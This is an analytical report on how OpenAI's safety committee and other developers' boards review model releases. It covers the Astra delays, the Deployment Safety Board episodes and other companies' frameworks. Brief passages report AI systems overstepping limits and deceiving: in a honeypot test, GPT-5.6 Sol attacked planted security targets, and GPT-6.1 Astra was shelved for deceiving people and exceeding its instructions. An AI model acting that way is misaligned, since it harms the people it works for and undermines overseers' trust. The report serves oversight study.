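The restart would have been a good time for the committee to make a formal decision. Managers had stopped the work because of a specific failure and had written new requirements in response. In a meeting of a few hours, the committee could have compared the evidence with those requirements and voted. If it did, OpenAI could easily have told the public but didn't.

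#### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI still intended to release Astra eventually.

OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after that announcement. That interval doesn't show how long safety work delayed the launch, because the original launch date is unclear and some of the work might have been necessary anyway. OpenAI wrote only that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" over several weeks.

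Much of what OpenAI published before the launch seems to address the second step in a delay, the condition for release. In one test, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A committee member should ask how many tests Astra's result is based on, because it can't prove that Astra would never attack such targets, just as 300 failed attempts to break a safeguard can't prove it is perfect.

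The larger problem was that OpenAI had no existing standard for ending the hold. It designated Astra as Critical before publishing the promised update to its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain criticized the safeguards as "improvised at the moment of need". OpenAI could fairly reply that the incident had taught it things no 2025 framework would have contained. But when managers write the conditions during a delay and also judge whether they have met them, they can easily settle for whatever they have managed to build. A body outside management should at least approve the conditions, and the SSC was the obvious choice.

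OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on September 1. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, on the model's abilities, but neither that report nor OpenAI's announcement names the person who approved the launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, that person would have been the chief executive or someone he designated.

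Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, describes the committee as having the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra, which the company had launched the week before. That sentence mentions Astra only as an example and does not report that the committee reviewed or approved it, though it could give that impression.

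OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, covers tests, safeguards and monitoring but does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment six days later, it described the committee's job only as governance over safety and security practices.

The committee probably reviewed Astra. Kolter's testimony refers to a "final review" of models, and it would be strange to skip that review for the first model at the highest risk level. But this is an inference from the committee's past practice, and it is not enough evidence to state that the SSC cleared Astra.

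The *Safety overview* also describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which OpenAI introduced for Astra and similar models. A model has to pass it before staff can use the model. This kind of check can hold back a model without a meeting, and it happens earlier than a launch review. The committee then needs to know the passing mark and who can change it or grant an exception.

#### The September training pause

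The public record has the least detail on OpenAI's second halt to training. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) links to a September 27 Guardian report that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models, and treats the halt as the company's own decision. It isn't clear which runs stopped, for how long, or who gave the order.

The report came out a day before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, so the two decisions may be connected. It also came a month after OpenAI restarted its large training run under stricter requirements. If the same run stopped again, a committee should ask whether those requirements had failed or had worked by catching a new problem early.

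#### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a planned launch over safety. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the model's October release. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

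According to Jackson, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, attributed the decision to bad results in alignment tests. The model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive people and to overstep its instructions to finish a task. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. That made the results more worrying, because a model that works alone for longer has more chances to deceive someone before anyone checks.

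OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, and that alignment helped justify the launch. Less than four weeks later, the next version did worse on alignment. A committee therefore can't assume that a new version is as safe as the last one, even when only the number after the decimal point has changed.

News outlets disagreed about whether this was a delay. Gangwar's headline called it a cancellation, the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said the company had chosen not to release the model. It isn't clear whether OpenAI set a specific condition for a later version to meet. With a written condition, outsiders could check whether the company had fixed the problem or had carried it over to a model with a new version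 number.

Jackson credited OpenAI for what he called a "seemingly unilateral decision", but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. His point also applies to the SSC, since it is part of OpenAI's nonprofit. Even so, a decision by the committee would have been harder for management to reverse.

Jain's explanation is enough to account for the hold, since the company's own tests found the problem. Christiano had joined the committee 19 days before OpenAI confirmed the decision, but there is no public evidence that he was responsible for it.

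OpenAI also had less to lose commercially by withholding the model than it might have. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the announcement, so it had new products to sell. A company with an aging product and a rival about to overtake it would find the same decision much harder. A board committee has to be ready for that situation, which none of the four postponements clearly tested.

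### When management stops first

A committee hasn't failed if managers delay a launch themselves. Managers who expect hard questions from the committee have a reason to stop a bad launch, and the committee may have most of its influence this way. Managers can also act within hours. But they could make the same decision at a company whose committee does nothing, so a delay by management is weak evidence that the committee is effective.

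Managers can also lift their own hold at any time. For example, the safety team might persuade the chief executive to wait in September, but he might change his mind in October after a competitor launches. If the committee treats the matter as settled because management has already paused the launch, it may not hear about the change until the model is public.

A new committee can prevent this without taking over every postponement. When managers hold back a covered model or training run for safety reasons, they should tell the chair within a day and state what would have to change before they go ahead. They stay in charge of the hold as long as they keep to that condition. If they want to drop or weaken it, they must first give the committee a few days to decide whether to impose a formal delay.

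Some managers may describe safety delays as ordinary scheduling changes to keep the committee from getting involved. The safety staff will usually know the real reason for a delay, so the committee should use its private meetings with them to ask which launches or training runs have been delayed since the last meeting, and why.

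## Protecting the committee from the chief executive's influence

A chief executive who wants a model to launch rarely has to defy the safety committee. Easier options include leaving something out of a briefing, backing a friendlier candidate for a vacant seat, or promising customers a date before the committee has met. Outsiders may never hear about any of these.

OpenAI ran into this problem before the SSC existed. In 2022 and 2023, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was responsible for reviewing models before release. Testimony and press reports describe three occasions on which someone went around the DSB, misreported its decisions, or wrongly claimed that a model did not need its review.

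### The Deployment Safety Board

The DSB was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models in products such as the Bing search engine. Despite its name, it was not a committee of either company's board of directors. Its members came from the two companies. Much of what is public about the DSB comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, but accounts of the trial do not list the members.

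The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports on a trial deposition by Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board until November 2023. She said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry. The DSB was therefore a young body without settled tests, and a busy executive could easily have seen its reviews as a formality.

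#### The test in India

Microsoft gave Bing users in India a version of GPT-4 before the DSB had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, described the incident in court, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this version posed a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

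According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the complaint against Altman is that he failed to tell the nonprofit's board about the test. That is a failing only if he knew about it in time to tell them. Microsoft ran the test, so it is not an example of Altman skipping a review.

#### The three GPT-4 features

According to the same article, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

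This account is weaker evidence than sworn testimony, and Altman may have misremembered or expected the other two approvals to follow shortly. But the directors relied on him to report the DSB's decisions, and for a while they believed something false about a safety review. Sending the decisions directly from the DSB to the board would have prevented the mistake, whatever its cause.

#### GPT-4 Turbo

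Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, gave the most specific testimony, in a video deposition that the jury saw on May 6, 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and Kwon's account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the DSB reviewed the model.

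Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. By the middle of that month, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever had described the conversation in a memo to the independent directors. He had heard about it from Murati, so his memo does not confirm her account.

Molo went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released the model without a safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But if Murati is right, the review did happen because she didn't take Altman's word for it, so the episode is evidence of a false claim about a safety review rather than a skipped review.

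Murati now runs a rival AI company, so her testimony calls for some caution. But she did not side with the directors who dismissed Altman. She testified that their decision had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and she said her criticism of him was entirely about management. When asked whether he had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she said "Not always", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

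#### Altman's reply

Altman took the stand on May 12. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. Piedmont Exedra reported that he would not concede that the board had dismissed him for lying, and that he attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

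None of these general answers explains why he thought the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo. He might have misunderstood a lawyer, or heard from one other than Kwon. The verdict doesn't resolve this either, because the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on that basis.

### What carries over to the SSC

The SSC is much better protected than the DSB was. None of its five members works for OpenAI, and Altman left it in September 2024. Agreements with two state attorneys general back its authority, while nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft is known to have had the power to enforce a DSB review.

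But nobody overruled the DSB in any of the three episodes. Microsoft went ahead without it, the directors heard a wrong account of its decisions, and Murati was told that it had no role. The SSC's power to halt a release would not have prevented this, because members can halt only a release they know about. The legal backing does make the consequences of getting caught more serious. An executive who falsely told the SSC that lawyers had exempted a model could now face questions from a regulator as well as from a colleague.

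The three episodes also date from 2023 or earlier, under the same chief executive but before OpenAI had either its Preparedness Framework or an independent safety committee. There is no public evidence that anyone has misled the SSC in the same way. The episodes are a good reason to ask for safeguards but do not prove that the present committee has failed.

The India test raises the separate problem that a business partner may also be able to release a model. Altman testified that Microsoft can commercialize OpenAI's work only to the extent that OpenAI does so itself or with other partners. If OpenAI holds something back for safety reasons, he said, "Microsoft doesn't get that either". By his account, a halt by the SSC would also bind Microsoft, but it would not help if a partner released the model before anyone had decided whether to hold it. A developer's contracts should therefore forbid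 partners to give users a new model until the developer confirms in writing that the safety review is complete.

### Five routes of influence

| Route | Sign an outsider could see | Safeguard | What OpenAI is known to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what reaches the committee | A later report reveals a serious problem, and the company won't say when the committee heard of it. | Sessions without management, and a direct line from safety staff to the chair | A right to demand information, contact with safety teams, and observer seats on the company's board for two members |
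| Voting on the committee's membership | A critical member leaves early, with no reason given. | Fixed terms, and votes by independent directors only | At least two Foundation-only directors, including the chair; no published terms |
| Announcing launch dates before review | The company advertises a date while testing is still under way. | No public date or firm promise to customers before the review | No known rule |
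| Controlling staff and budget | Safety teams lose their leaders or disappear, and the committee has no staff of its own. | A separate budget, staff and lawyers | A promise of free support for the Foundation; no known committee staff or lawyers |
| Being hard to dismiss | There is no obvious successor, and employees or investors have money riding on one person. | A succession plan, and penalties short of dismissal | The Foundation's power over the company's board; no known succession plan |

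Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A member may leave because they are ill, and a company may reorganize a team because the old structure worked badly. Several signs around the same disputed launch would be more worrying than one alone.

#### Deciding what reaches the committee

Tasha McCauley, who served on OpenAI's nonprofit board until November 2023, testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Their oversight depended on that information. According to TechCrunch, CEO Sam Altman had not told them about the decision to launch ChatGPT. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, although he said he did not benefit from it.

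Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, not to Altman. A senior employee with a serious complaint about the chief executive should not have to find their own private way to raise it. The head of safety, and at least one person below that level, should have the right to contact the committee's chair at any time. Managers should need the committee's consent to dismiss either of them or cut their pay. OpenAI isn't known to have either rule, or to guarantee the SSC private meetings with safety staff.

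Murati's check with Kwon suggests another rule, which takes almost no effort to follow. If an executive says that the lawyers, the testers or an outside expert have cleared something, the committee should hear it from them directly. The committee should accept a claim that a model needs no review only if the general counsel has signed it and sent it to the chair.

#### Voting on the members

Altman has one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. A single vote rarely decides who joins a committee, but a chief executive also talks to the other directors between meetings and knows more about the company than most of them.

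The earlier board had a dispute of this kind over Toner, who had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. According to TechCrunch's account of McCauley's testimony, Altman lied to another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that he had also supported removing Toner but gave no reason, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me,’ OpenAI’s Greg Brockman*.

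Brockman also said he had favored removing Adam D'Angelo, or at least having him recuse himself from some matters, after D'Angelo's company, Quora, launched a chatbot in February 2023 that competed with ChatGPT. The conflict of interest was a fair concern, but removing D'Angelo would have deprived the board of one of the four directors who later voted to dismiss Altman. He now sits on the SSC. Managers can have a good reason for wanting a critic gone, but the independent directors should be the ones to judge it, and they should consider a recusal before a removal.

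The SSC has some protection from the chief executive's influence. The agreements with the attorneys general bar its chair from the company's board. Fortune noted that the chair, Zico Kolter, is the only person named in California's memorandum apart from the attorney general, so OpenAI would find it hard to replace him quietly. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment, it did not specify a term or the grounds on which the board could remove him from the committee. Members of a new committee should serve staggered terms of perhaps three years, and the committee should publish a departing member's own explanation for leaving.

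#### Announcing the date first

Once a launch date is public, committee members deciding whether a model is ready must also decide whether the company should break a promise, disappoint customers and explain itself to reporters. This puts pressure on them even if the chief executive applies none.

This route is the easiest for outsiders to check. They can compare when a company first mentions a launch date with the dates of the tests in the system card. If important tests finished after the announcement, the company committed to a date before it had the results. A vague promise such as "in the coming weeks" does less harm, since the company can wait a little longer without publicly backing down.

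OpenAI isn't known to have any rule on this. A simple one would keep exact launch dates out of advertisements and sales contracts until the review is over, and require any earlier promise to customers to state that it depends on the review. The sales team will object that large customers need time to prepare, but it can give them a range of dates, as long as the latest date is late enough that the committee can still say no.

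#### Controlling staff and budget

The chief executive also has power over the people the committee relies on. Campbell testified that in 2024 managers told her they were dissolving her team, which worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence. They let its members look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her continue the work, and she left.

OpenAI had also broken up its Superalignment team, which was meant to prevent extreme risks from far more advanced AI, after both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024. The Sun Journal reported that OpenAI announced the resignation of one of them, Sutskever, the day after it launched GPT-4o. A company can choose when to announce resignations, so the absence of announced resignations before a launch is weak evidence that the safety staff were content.

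Neither case proves that Altman was punishing anyone. But losing the people who understood a risk best affects a committee in much the same way, whatever the motive. The committee should be able to ask managers to postpone such a reorganization.

Employees' financial stakes matter too. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that his stake in the company was worth more than $50 million. A committee that gets all its information from employees who own shares should want a few analysts who own none. An employee with a large stake can still be honest about a dangerous model, and Achiam once challenged Musk over safety in front of the whole staff.

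The committee also needs **its own lawyers**. The company's general counsel normally works under the chief executive, and can't comfortably advise directors who are in a dispute with that person. Witnesses at the trial accused the 2023 board of following bad legal advice when it dismissed Altman, although experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) said poor governance was the more likely cause. Either way, the committee should choose a law firm before a crisis begins, pay it from a budget that managers can't cut, and make sure it does no other work for the company.

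#### Being hard to dismiss

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the decision last. In November 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after employees sided with him and Microsoft worked to bring him back, and the directors who still opposed him stepped down.

Timing contributed to this result, because the dismissal coincided with a tender offer in which employees could sell some of their shares, as TechCrunch pointed out. Musk's lawyer played in court a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman was asked about the board's authority over him. California Insider wrote that Altman appeared to acknowledge former directors' claim that he had kept de facto control of the board.

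The Foundation now has firmer legal control over the company's board, but that does not make Altman easier to replace. Employees could threaten to leave again, and investors have more at stake than they did in 2023. Directors who expect to fail if they try to remove him may not try, and they may also ask for less in smaller disputes.

A succession plan would help if the board had to dismiss the chief executive. The board should know who could run the company the next morning, whether that person has agreed to do it, and what it would tell employees about their shares. It should also have penalties short of dismissal, because a board with no other penalty will usually do nothing. For example, if a chief executive misled the safety committee about a test, the board could give the power to approve launches to another executive for six months.

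### Kolter's experience and Altman's two seats

Kolter's testimony is the main evidence that the SSC doesn't have these problems. He said he had met no pushback when the committee used its authority, and he told the court, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He has chaired the committee since it became independent, so he is better placed than any outsider to know whether managers have openly resisted it.

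OpenAI's side called Kolter as a witness, but the main difficulty with his answer is that he can vouch only for the disputes he knows about. Someone who uses one of the five routes well does not push back at all. In the winter of 2022, the directors could also have said that nobody was resisting their oversight, because they still believed that the DSB had approved all three GPT-4 features. Toner learned only later that it had not. Kolter's observer seat on the company's board gives him a better chance of discovering such problems than the old board had.

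Altman, the chief executive whose launches the SSC reviews, sits on both boards. On the Foundation's board, he can take part in decisions about the SSC's members and resources, and in any attempt to overrule it. On the company's board, he helps oversee the managers who have to carry out the committee's orders.

There is a case for keeping Altman on the company's board, where chief executives commonly sit. Directors can question him in person, and he hears their reasons for a decision directly. The case for keeping him on the Foundation's board is weaker, because that board's main job with respect to the company is to control it. He could instead attend the Foundation's board as a non-voting observer, as Kolter and Christiano already do on the company's board.

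If the Foundation wants to keep the chief executive as a full director, he could leave the room and give up his vote whenever it discusses the SSC's membership, budget or decisions. OpenAI has not disclosed whether he already does this. It could do so in one sentence without revealing anything confidential about a model.

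## How other frontier AI developers arrange board review

Most other frontier developers leave the release decision to managers, and the board oversees those managers along with the rest of the business. There are two partial exceptions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an outside trust that elects most of its directors. Naver, a South Korean internet company, has a framework that requires some risk decisions to go to the board.

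### Anthropic: who approves a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the company's specialists write a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. The report and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

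Those two people "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for development or release. They must then promptly share the decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of the directors. The policy therefore does not ordinarily require managers to ask the board before they decide.

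The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. If a new model could help someone make a weapon, but rivals already sell models that would help just as much, Anthropic could argue that its own release adds little danger. When an argument like this plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

It makes sense to require consent here, because a company can use its rivals' behavior to excuse almost any release. But the rule has some weak points:

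- The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on what the policy means. A manager may therefore decide whether an argument played a "major" role, and so whether managers need consent.
- The board and the Trust approve a Risk Report, not a launch. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and not with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it has to publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not expressly require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis.
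- The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. It does not need the Trust's agreement, even to remove the Trust's own right of approval.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gave cautious directors a firmer rule to rely on. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

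Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations. One is when it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It remains free to pause in other cases. A director who wants to stop a launch can still argue for doing so, but can less often cite a rule that requires it.

#### What the board and the Trust hear

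In its policy, Anthropic promises the Trust regular briefings on training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. Anthropic says the Trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report since April 2026, and that the company needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. OpenAI's committee has no publicly known right of that kind.

The board receives a quarterly update on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two people who decide on releases, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive.

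None of this information has to arrive before a particular launch. External reviewers get a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, when users may already have had the model for weeks. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing the external review before the board and the Trust do theirs, and says it may require this later.

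An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for the board to approve the company's tests in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024, explaining that its best tests changed too often. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that its committee would approve the criteria for launching a model. A committee can address Anthropic's practical objection by approving the level of risk that a test has to rule out and leaving the choice of test to the staff.

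### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, describes it as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain, over time, the power to elect a majority of the board. The Trust had that power by the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and it elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and the co-founders' company holds 50.1% of that vote.

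Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, which means they don't gain if the company earns more. The Trust's special shares carry no right to profits and no vote on matters put to shareholders generally.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Trust's existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. One of the Trust's five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

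#### Stopping a launch through the Trust

Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic will release a model in four days and that an outside tester has bypassed the model's biological-weapons safeguards. If Anthropic's case for release does not depend on marginal risk, the company does not need the Trust's approval. Neither the Responsible Scaling Policy nor the amended filing's summary of the Trust's rights lets the trustees delay the release.

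They could ask the directors they elected to call an urgent board meeting, where four votes would be enough to instruct the chief executive to wait. But directors must use their own judgment and balance the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects. An Anthropic director may therefore legitimately weigh lost sales against the danger. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety matters.

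If the directors refused, the Trust could remove and replace them. New directors would need time to read the evidence before voting, and by then the model would probably be public. The threat of removal may well influence directors months before a launch, but it is poorly suited to decisions that must be made within days.

The Trust's majority is also weaker than it looks, because one of its four seats has an additional approval requirement and the Trust can freely fill only three of the seven. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), listed three directors elected by the Trust, three elected by shareholders, and a Trust seat that had been empty since Jay Kreps left in May and was still vacant in early October 2026. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest.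 If the board had split over a launch, with Trust-elected directors against shareholder-elected ones, Amodei might have decided the outcome after approving the launch himself.

Anthropic adopted a new charter for its share offering, so anyone assessing the board today should check whether that charter keeps the tie-break and whether the Trust has filled the seat. A new developer can avoid the problem by adopting a rule that a tied vote on a model's safety delays its launch.

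#### How independent and how expert the Trust is

Critics had reason to wonder whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had any real power when nobody outside the company had seen its governing agreement. The LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that such an agreement could easily leave the Trust powerless in practice, even if its drafters meant well. Anthropic has since filed the agreement with its share offering, but OpenAI has not done the same with the contract that defines its own committee's rights.

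Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Two of its appointments fit that description. Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, had joined, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment in October. Both men can probably judge whether an argument is careful, but neither is known for testing AI models.

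That matters less for the Trust than it would for a safety committee, because the trustees mainly choose directors. Whether those directors can judge a release matters more. Vas Narasimhan, whom the Trust appointed, runs the drug company Novartis and, according to Anthropic, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He is used to needing a regulator to agree that a product is safe before his company can sell it.

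Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) that the choice of trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). He noted that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the Trust's independence.

### Anthropic's board committees

Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing describes a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma also reports that Anthropic decides on development and deployment case by case, and that its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use.

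This committee is the closest counterpart to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but its power to "help oversee" is much weaker than a power to require a halt. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the committee and assigns the board's role in approving Risk Reports to the whole board. When asked who has the final say over a dangerous release, Frazier said he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate in the prospectus for managers to defer to the board.

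Sharma, who sits on an international AI standards committee, thought investors should ask how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the Trust. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no procedure for this. If the board approved a Risk Report that relied on marginal risk but the Trust did not, managers would have to wait, because the policy requires both approvals. In every other case, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would prevail unless a majority of the board stepped in.

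Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest commercial partners, have little say over who sits on its board. They held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock after the offering, not counting the banks' extra shares, but Zinner reports that these shares carry no vote on general matters. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing capacity, and those contracts may still give them influence.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

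These developers all belong to much larger companies, except Meta, which is itself a large company. Their boards oversee advertising, shopping, cloud computing or rockets as well as AI, and a single model launch is a small part of the agenda. The arrangements below come from frameworks the companies published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may have different rules.

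**Google DeepMind** uses several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, according to the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. When a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, its developers must write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. General release can go ahead only after the appropriate body finds that argument adequate.

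This is formally a power to approve, but the people who hold it are part of the company whose product they are judging. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent, has an Audit and Compliance Committee that oversees major risks. The framework does not require a launch to wait for that committee.

Under **Microsoft's** February 2025 framework, staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. Staff must argue in the recommendation that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees responsible AI as one of several subjects. Microsoft also took part in the earlier Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI.

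The advantage of this arrangement is that a named executive is responsible, so nobody can blame a committee if a launch goes wrong. The executives answer to the same chief executive, who can overrule them or give the job to someone else.

**Meta**'s February 2025 framework gave the launch decision to a leadership team. After specialists assess the remaining risk, the team can approve the model, ask for more testing or require stronger safeguards. Under a fixed rule, Meta should stop developing any model that reaches the framework's critical risk threshold. Meta's board has an Audit and Risk Oversight Committee, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of shareholder votes. Directors who blocked a launch he wanted could lose their seats at the next annual meeting.

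**Amazon** likewise left the go/no-go decision to senior leadership in its 2025 framework, after a review of how well the safeguards work.

**xAI**, which Elon Musk founded, planned in its August 2025 framework to make particular employees the "owners" of particular risks. That makes people less likely to assume someone else is watching a risk, but an owner who reports to the chief executive has no independent power to stop a launch. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the relevant board is SpaceX's. A safety committee there might reasonably limit its work to rockets, so it matters whether a committee's charter mentions AI models.

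### Naver's route to the board

Naver is smaller than these companies, but its 2024 AI safety framework gives its board a more direct role. A company center brings teams together to discuss the risks of AI systems. A risk management working group then decides which issues to send to the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision.

Naver's directors decide the most serious cases before managers announce a decision, so they don't have to reverse one. South Korean law requires the boards of large listed companies to have a majority of outside directors. The weak point is the working group, which chooses what the board sees and could settle a difficult case without the directors. Naver could fix this by listing the events that must always go to the board.

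The table compares these arrangements with OpenAI's. "None known" means only that no delay by that body is publicly known. A framework describes a procedure but does not record how often a company has used it.

| Developer | Reviewing body | Level | Power over release | Members from outside management | Known formal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SSC | Board | Can require a halt | All five | Two requests |
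| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management | Decide | None | None known |
| Anthropic, if marginal risk plays a major role | Board and Trust | Board and outside body | Both must approve the Risk Report | All trustees and some directors | None known |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Management | Must accept the safety case before general release | None named in the framework | None known |
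| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Management | Decide | None | None known |
| Meta | Leadership team | Management | Decides | None named in the framework | None known |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Management | Decides | None named in the framework | None known |
| xAI | Employees who own particular risks | Management | Unclear | None named in the framework | None known |
| Naver | Board or its risk management committee | Board | Decides the issues sent to it | Outside directors | None known |

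### How a 2025 study scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, compares the published frameworks of twelve developers. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations from the framework, the researchers' reasoning and a suggested improvement.

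The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Board-level oversight belongs to the governance group, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest overall score | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Median overall score | 18% |
| Lowest overall score | 8% (Cohere) |
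| Median governance score | 20% |
| Governance score of an imaginary company with the best practice on every criterion | 75% |
| Median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer | 0% |
| Companies scoring 0% for the involvement of internal audit | 7 of 12 |

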